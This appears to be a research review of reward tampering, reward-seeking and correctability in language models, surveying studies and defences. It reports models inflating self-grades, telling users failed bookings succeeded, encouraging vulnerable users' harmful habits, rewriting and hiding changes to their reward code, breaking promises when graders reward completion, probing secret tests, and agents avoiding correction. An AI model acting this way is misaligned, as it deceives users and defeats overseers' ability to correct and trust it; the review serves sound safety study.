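When Llama's own grades of its summaries set its reward, the reward came close to 1 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. Under outside grading alone, accuracy was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not count, so the link to the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. The outside score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, so even good summaries can score low. Some of the remaining 0.55 may therefore reflect a strict measure rather than overconfidence.

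Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But a correct answer adds no reward once the grade is already 1, so the accuracy may instead reflect an existing skill that training left intact.

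Both models are small by current standards, and writing down a high number is one of the simplest forms of tampering. A larger model might not do this, or might tamper less visibly. Self-rewarding methods that train on pairs of answers are less vulnerable to inflated scores because they use only the ranking of the answers.

### Questions that decide the reward

If the reward depends on what users say they want, a model can also raise it by influencing what they say, without tampering with the score.

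Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 from each user who wants short answers and 0.4 from each user who wants long ones, and half of users want each. If it asks a neutral question, users reply truthfully and the average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If it asks a leading question, such as "Shall I spare you the long version?", 90% of users reply "short" and the average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The leading question hasn't changed what anyone wants. If the extra "short" replies come from users who want long answers, and short answers are worth nothing to them, the true average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54.

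Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward function it learns on average. The process in the example is riggable because a neutral question leads, on average, to an equal mix of the reward for short answers and the reward for long ones, while a leading question leads to a mix of 90% and 10%.

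They call a process uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward and the agent can only discover those facts. Formally, for every reward function R and every history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history affects the learned reward only by showing which environment the agent is in.

Keeping the average reward function fixed is not enough to prevent manipulation. In one example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns 1 for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to earn 1 for losing instead. Under either choice, the agent has an equal chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for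 losing.

A riggable process can also make an agent avoid learning. Suppose the model can already predict with certainty that a user wants a long answer, but the learning rule treats both preferences as equally likely until the user states one. If the model asks, it can earn a reward of 0.4. If it writes a short answer without asking, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues found this behaviour in a small simulation where an agent can ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and became a banker. It valued this plan at 4.9, but its reward under the parents' actual answer was −0.1.

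These agents plan using information about how their reward is learned. In ordinary training on human comparisons, the policy does not ask the annotators questions, so it has little opportunity to rig its reward this way. An assistant that asks users for their preferences and is then scored on their replies would have more opportunity. It could learn to do this without planning, because trial and error would reinforce whichever question led to higher scores.

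### Users who rate the model

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

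In another setting, users discussed harmful habits with the model as if it were a therapist, and some rated it highly for encouraging those habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. If encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.7, the average over all users rises by only 0.014, but training still reinforces encouragement in the conversations where it raises the rating.

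The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded after this filtering, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

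All the conversations were short, and no real users took part. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator and so cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but most automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

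OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). That should penalise flattery that users later regret. But Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods get better at pursuing long-term feedback, because a model could then gain from gradually changing what users like.

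The evidence that models learn to mislead paid evaluators is more contested. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story and ten minutes to check each program. People approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs.

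Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the policy lacked the information to answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but not check it. When they reran one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

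The newer model also stopped losing accuracy when Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back into the text, though it learned little, so missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and cite the problems with user feedback as evidence. But they object that the study provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training with annotators.

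### Models that alter their own reward

Agents with access to files and code could change the reward function directly. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a model that had learned to game other rewards altered its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. Anthropic calls this the first demonstration that a language model can progress from milder gaming to altering its reward function without being trained to do so.

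Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced the rate of tampering substantially, but not to zero. Standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour in the study and told the models that they were in training, so it made no claim about how often the models then in use would tamper in realistic conditions.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined how learning to exploit a reward affects a model's wider behaviour. Misaligned behaviour clearly increased once models began to hack their rewards, and it did not increase in runs where they never learned to. Models whose training prompts presented such hacking as acceptable behaved about as well as models that had never hacked. Training on synthetic documents also taught a model that hacking was acceptable, but did not protect it in the same way. These experiments concern reward hacking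 in general, so they don't show how often models would tamper with the reward itself.

### Separating the score from the action

In the self-grading experiment, taking the grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation. This works if developers have another source of reward. But Africa and Ting warn that a model which understands its situation could still inflate its grades to influence human trust or deployment decisions.

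*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers the harder case in which an agent can influence every source of feedback. At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating.

For example, suppose a supervisor rates honest work 0.6 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 1 to any rating given at that step. The agent chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent carries out, so work gets 0.6 and tampering gets 1. If the rated action is instead drawn separately from the one carried out, the agent tampers in half the steps regardless of which action is rated, which adds 0.5 to the average rating of both. Work then averages 1.1 and tampering 0.5. The difference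 is 0.6 in favour of work, the same as if the agent could not tamper.

Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the expected policy update under their method if the tampering shifts all ratings in a given state by the same amount. In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained with standard algorithms tampered, while agents trained with their method avoided it and still did their tasks well.

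The proof doesn't cover an agent that changes only some ratings. Suppose that tampering persuades the supervisor, for that step, to raise its rating of tampering from 0 to 2 but keep its rating of work at 0.6. If the policy tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 2p. Training therefore discourages tampering when p is below 0.3 and reinforces it when p is above 0.3. Separate draws may keep rare tampering from becoming more frequent but fail to reduce tampering that is already common.

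The supervisor also has to judge the long-term effects of an action without seeing them. That may be possible for a move in a simple game, but it is much harder for a change to a large program.

### Judging plans by the current reward

If an agent plans ahead, its designers can change how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a standard agent with one that uses its current reward function to judge all future outcomes. If S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t the reward function in force then, and k the present, the two agents maximise

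standard: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

current reward: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose an agent can either try to fix a bug, with a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1, or edit the reward code so that it always returns 1. A standard agent expects 0.6 from trying the fix and 1 from editing the code, so it edits the code. An agent that scores both options with the current reward code expects 0.6 from trying the fix and 0 from the edit, which leaves the bug in place, so it tries the fix.

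The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. If the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, and those actions score worse under its current reward function, it has an incentive to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the agent that avoids this by planning as if its current reward function would always guide its actions. This version has no incentive to prevent a correction or to bring one about.

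They illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Uses the current reward and foresees how a correction would change its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
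| Uses the current reward and plans as if it would never change | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The guarantee for the last agent assumes that its reward function affects the world only through its own actions. This assumption would fail if, for example, people could read the reward function and decided whether to cooperate based on it. The agent might then gain by changing its reward function.

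This is harder to apply to a language model, because standard training uses whatever score it receives and does not control how the model plans. Developers can approximate the idea by scoring each finished task with a protected copy of the reward code, so that editing the working copy does not raise the score. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this isolation to last indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences.

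Protecting the reward function also doesn't protect its inputs. An agent could leave the reward code alone and forge the test report the code reads. One proposed solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. An agent that forged the report would still believe the tests had failed, so forging it wouldn't increase the reward. This requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to train one that can.

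### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An uninfluenceable reward-learning process removes the agent's incentive to steer what it learns. One way to build such a process is to treat users' replies as evidence of what they want rather than as the definition of the reward.

In the example of short and long answers, everyone who wants a short answer replies "short" to the leading question, and so do 80% of those who want a long one. An agent that knows this concludes that a user who replies "short" has only a 56% chance (0.5/0.9) of wanting a short answer. It expects a reward of 0.54 after the leading question and 0.70 after the neutral one, so it asks the neutral question.

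The agent has to know how often the leading question misleads people. If it wrongly assumes that all replies are truthful, it expects 0.94 and asks the leading question. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn this from the replies alone, because it never observes the true reward. The designers therefore have to specify how replies depend on what people want. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that no observation can supply this assumption about human error.

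Another approach avoids that assumption by using a counterfactual. The agent maximises the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as always asking the neutral question. A leading question may still get the reply "short", but it doesn't change what the user would have said to the neutral one. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulation, the harmless policy was to ask the mother. The agent that maximised the counterfactual reward function took the correct job in the case where the standard agent avoided its parents.

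The agent then has to predict what would have happened under the harmless policy, which can be difficult and require a lot of computation. It may also ignore a genuine correction if users would not have made it under that policy. For example, if the agent causes an accident and users respond by changing its reward, the agent would disregard the change if the harmless policy would not have caused the accident.

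Neither approach limits how the agent gathers information. Everitt and colleagues note that it could learn more about people's preferences by interrogating them forcefully. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle much in advance.

Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns through a process it cannot influence but plans as if that process would never change. The agent then has no incentive to stop people from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, people can switch to a rule that keeps the current reward function until they change it themselves.

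## Finding out what the trained model pursues

Coding models can get the same test scores whether they aim to write working code, aim to pass tests, or have no aim. Researchers have tried to tell such models apart by inferring a reward function from a model's responses, and by changing the information a model has about its grader to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

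Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A training step does not require such a preference, because it only strengthens whatever led to the reward.

In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Suppose the agent later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the agent more likely to press it again, but its training so far has not led it to choose actions for that effect. If the agent plans ahead and aims to clear up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing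 it would train the agent to press the button instead of clearing up rubbish.

Some theorems guarantee that an agent will learn the reward-maximising policy, but they assume very thorough exploration. Turner argues that an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. In the self-grading experiments by Africa and Ting, the policies probably found inflated grades because a high number is easy to write by chance. Few real systems make their reward so easy to inflate.

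Turner expects trained agents to value reward weakly, if at all, though he concedes that some people value it for its own sake. A common objection is that training selects for high reward. He answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it.

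This answer works only while reward and task coincide, and with imperfect graders they don't. Suppose that in 5 of 100 coding tasks, the tests require something the user didn't ask for. A model that follows the request passes 95 tasks, and one that works out what the tests check passes all 100, so training favours attention to the tests on those five tasks. A model could also learn a separate habit for each mismatch, but those habits wouldn't help with new mismatches. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect longer training to make models more likely to track the grader, because doing so scores well in many different environments.

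Language models also differ from Turner's agent because they are trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. Reward can therefore strengthen existing reasoning about the grader. Turner acknowledged that he had not yet analysed this case.

A model could also pursue reward as a means to something else. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly while it is evaluated in training but very differently once deployed. Such a model might seek high scores so that training leaves its other goals unchanged. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives closely related to reward are at least as plausible as a desire for high reward in the current episode, and that they carry different risks.

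These accounts make different predictions once the grader's preferences and the designers' intentions come apart:

| Situation | Model that pursues the task | Model that values reward for itself | Model that uses reward as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards what the designers intend | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| The model learns that the grader rewards something else | Does the task | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |
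| No grader is present | Does the task | Hard to predict | Pursues its other goal |

### Reconstructing a reward from outputs

Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to audit a trained model by treating the model's responses, instead of a human expert's, as the demonstrations. They look for a reward function that explains how these responses differ from those the model gave before training.

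Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward function to score non-toxic text, which stood for the trained model's behaviour, above toxic text, which stood for its earlier behaviour. The fitted rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the researchers retrained the smaller model on its fitted reward, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%. Training with the original classifier had lowered it to 6.7%.

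The fit used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, so the researchers had already specified which difference mattered. They kept the reward function from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these performed similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because developers can choose the version that suits them. But it is a problem for an audit, whose aim is to establish what one particular model has learned.

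### A distribution instead of a single answer

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep the competing answers and attach probabilities to them. They describe each response y by a list of numbers φ(y), taken from the language model's internal representation, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(y). The probability of preferring the trained model's response y⁺ to the original model's response y⁻ is then

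P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( α · θ · ( φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) ) )

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and α is a fixed scale. Bayes' theorem turns a vague initial distribution over the weights θ into a narrower one that fits the observed pairs.

Suppose there are only two features, politeness and length, and α is 1. If every response from the trained model is one unit more polite and one unit longer than the original model's, weights of 2 on politeness and 0 on length predict an 88% preference for the trained model's response. Weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, predict the same preference, so these comparisons can't distinguish a preference for politeness from one for length. A distribution over the weights can show this uncertainty, which a single estimate would hide. A pair of responses that differ only in length would help to resolve it.

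Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced. For models trained to avoid toxic text, the final reward scored the right response higher in 75.2% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On a helpfulness task, accuracy was about 73% with both.

They then used the inferred rewards to train the original 1-billion-parameter model. With the reward from the first round, the policy avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true classifier. An auditor who stopped after one round would therefore have had a description of the model's objective that failed when used for training.

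The distribution also shows when the audit may be unreliable. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked whether uncertainty about the reward could identify the resulting responses. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random response to an altered prompt scores higher than a random response to an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.6 for the toxicity classifier's score.

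The distribution may still be too narrow, because the method approximates it by treating every weight as independent. In the example, suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the data then fix their sum to within about 0.1. The true standard deviation of each weight is about 0.7, since one can rise as the other falls. The independent approximation gives about 0.1, which wrongly implies that the data determine how much politeness and length each count.

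The narrowing of the distribution over the rounds is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same distribution from the same data in one round or five. Bou and colleagues found a much narrower distribution with five rounds than with one, with about the same accuracy. If both used the same pairs, the extra certainty comes from the approximation. The training runs are better evidence that the later rewards improved.

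All of this concerns continuations of about 20 tokens and rewards that are simple sums of fixed features. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that such sums are too restrictive for complex behaviour.

### Splitting the reward into readable features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, reconstruct the reward with a neural network and then take its scores apart. For each prompt x, they sample one response y⁺ from the trained model and K responses y_1 to y_K from the original model. The network R learns to identify the trained model's response by minimising

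−log [ exp( R(x, y⁺) ) / ( exp( R(x, y⁺) ) + Σ exp( R(x, y_j) ) ) ]

If K = 4 and all five responses have equal scores, the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is 1.61. If the trained model's response scores two points higher than each of the others, the fraction rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43. With K = 1, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

The best way to identify the trained model's response is to compare how many times more probable training made each candidate. The fitted R therefore approximates the logarithm of that ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. Apart from the factor β, this is the implicit reward that DPO uses, but here it is computed by a separate network whose internals researchers can examine. The method needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities or the original reward.

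The network's last layer adds up its internal activations with fixed weights. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward then becomes a sum

R(x, y) ≈ c + Σ ω_i · f_i(x, y)

where f_i is the strength of feature i in the response, ω_i is its effect on the score and c is a constant. If a feature for restating the question has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 points.

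The researchers need examples of reward hacking to find suspicious features. They compare each feature's average contribution on those examples with its usual contribution, and flag the feature if the difference exceeds two standard deviations. For example, if restating the question contributed 0.8 points in hacked responses and 0.1 points in general, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference would be 3.5 standard deviations and they would flag it. In models with a bias towards long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement, padding and needless caveats. In overcautious models it flagged 19, including stock refusals and safety phrases.

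### Results when the true reward is known

To measure accuracy, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against five existing reward models and tried to recover each one. Their main reported result is a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, close to the average of the linear correlations. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the responses, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the introduction's claim of at least 0.89 in every case is too strong. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards behaved much like the original policies. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

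The flagged features' contributions were then added up to detect hacked responses. This sum had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the proxy reward and simple rules. A simple rule did fairly well on long answers (0.79, compared with 0.88 for the sum) but poorly on the other two kinds.

Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, compared with 14.5% for the best rival method. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The size of the improvement suggests that the features correspond to something the model learned.

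In all three studies, however, researchers chose the reward, trained a model on it and then checked whether they could recover it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know the original reward and so cannot make this check. *IR3* also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it works best on faults that somebody has already noticed, a limit that Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. A behaviour that never appears in the samples will not be reflected in the reconstructed reward.

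Fitting a reward function more closely to a model's outputs would not show which goal the model has, because models with different goals but the same outputs yield the same reward function. To tell whether a model aims to write working code or to pass the tests, researchers have to put it in a situation where the two aims lead to different programs.

### Why researchers don't just tell the model

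Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI create such a situation by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will reward. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test's scoring program or a monitor during use.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit hacks its reward without reasoning about it, while a reward-seeker may behave perfectly because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

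The simplest experiment would state the grader's preference in the prompt, and sometimes this works. In one transcript, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In another transcript, the model reasoned that it should follow the user because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal to the user even though its reasoning was about the grader. The researchers say they picked these transcripts for illustration, so the transcripts don't show how common the behaviour is.

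Reading the model's reasoning alone is not enough. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3-series checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least some transcripts they took such actions without openly reasoning about the grader.

The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, which treat an invented fact as true. Each set of about 4,600 documents describes what some party prefers. The documents do not describe how AI models respond to those preferences, because a model might simply imitate the description.

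Most of the experiments use three choices of coding style that have no right answer. One is whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension, which is a single expression, or with a longer for-loop. The other two concern quotation marks and error handling.

### The grader gap and its two copies

Suppose the documents describe the grader as rewarding comprehensions, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be doing so to satisfy the grader. It may also have inferred that users want comprehensions too, or the documents may simply have brought them to its attention.

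The first of these alternative explanations made an early version of the measurement unusable. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not show which party the model was trained to please.

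The final method puts the grader in conflict with another party and trains two copies of the model on opposite versions of that conflict. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies read equally about both styles. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the result as

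grader gap = rate_f( G prefers f, D prefers ¬f ) − rate_f( G prefers ¬f, D prefers f )

Here f is one style, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader, D is the other party, and rate_f is the share of programs that use style f.

Suppose a model writes comprehensions 70% of the time from habit. If it ignores both the grader and the users, both copies write them 70% of the time and the gap is zero. If it follows the grader, the rates might be 90% and 30%, a gap of 60 points. If it follows the users, the rates might be reversed, for a gap of −60 points. With only one copy, we couldn't tell how much of a 90% rate came from habit.

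The researchers compare results across tests using log-odds instead of percentages. On that scale, a move from 50% to 73% counts about the same as one from 95% to 98%, so a model with a strong existing habit doesn't look indifferent to its grader just because its percentage moves only slightly.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers applied this method to several checkpoints from an o3-series reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

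The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and the three style choices, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed much less.

This comparison rules out the explanation that later checkpoints follow any instruction in their documents more readily. They may still absorb facts about graders more easily because they have had more exposure to graders. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that differences between the documents make one party more persuasive, although these differences could explain the trend only if they mattered more as training went on. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

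### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also measured honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

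| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewards completion, which is what one would expect if it already assumed its grader was like that. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty reduced the rate to 9%, even though they also described the company's leadership as wanting the task finished, so the model's honesty depended on what the grader rewarded rather than on what its developer wanted.

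In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The gap between the copies is still informative because both were given such text. In a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

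### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows in advance what o3 pursues, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their measurement on models they had trained to have particular leanings. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

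They also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack rewards on coding tasks. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, up from 33 in the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which agrees with Redwood's assessment that it had learned the hacking less strongly. The documents never mentioned the hacks Redwood trained, so narrow coding tricks can't easily explain the increase.

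These checks are less demanding than an audit of an unknown model. The three fine-tuned models had strong, simple loyalties, whereas an ordinary model may have weak ones that vary with the task. For the reward hackers, the answer treated as correct was only a reasonable guess, since a model can hack from habit. The results still show that the method doesn't always identify the grader as what the model pursues, and that its findings change with training in the expected direction.

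The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points. This suggests that some reward-seeking can occur in a released model, at least in choices of coding style, where following the grader does no obvious harm.

The findings count against a simple version of Turner's view, in which information about the grader hardly affects a trained model, but they don't show that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. To be a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, a model must also prefer getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. The even-number transcript comes close to presenting that choice, but the broken promises don't, because in those cases the rewarded action also completes the task.

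### Signs in other models

Evidence from other developers is mainly about awareness of the grader, which is weaker than reward-seeking because a model can notice a grader without trying to please it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. Anthropic's suppression of the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

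Models can also target the process that scores them. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation had tried to learn how their scorer worked. These actions show interest in the scorer, but a model might seek such information to complete its assigned task or to please a grader.

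### How reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also misbehave in other settings. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training, according to a summary by Højmark and colleagues.

Højmark and colleagues explain this by the gap between what the designers want and what the grader rewards. If a test rewards a program that only pretends to work, each update strengthens the model's tendency to pursue a high score over the real task. A model could carry that tendency into situations that have nothing to do with tests. On this explanation, the damage comes from learning to disregard the designers' intentions, rather than from the coding trick itself.

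A remedy called inoculation prompting gives some support to this account. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so hacking no longer conflicts with their stated wishes. Even when the rewarded action stays the same, it leads to less misconduct of other kinds. *Shallow Beliefs* found a similar contrast between models whose training prompts allowed hacking and models whose prompts did not. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial, and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation prompting could still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

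Ordinary training against misconduct may not remove reward-seeking once it has developed. Suppose developers start to reward a model for keeping promises. A model that values honesty will keep its promises, but so will a reward-seeking model that has noticed the new reward. Both get the same score, so the training doesn't favor either motive, and the reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader now checks promises.

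## Uncertainty about the reward as a reason to accept correction

Developers who cannot tell which goal a model has learned will want to be able to stop and retrain it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose designing the machine to maximise a person's reward without being sure what that reward is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the machine learns something about its objective.

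### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward at every step:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Later papers call this setup an assistance game.

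In an assistance game, the person can gain by teaching the robot, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the demonstrator acts as if no machine were watching. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.53, and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50.

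This works only if the robot knows how the person chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done for other values of θ.

### The off-switch game

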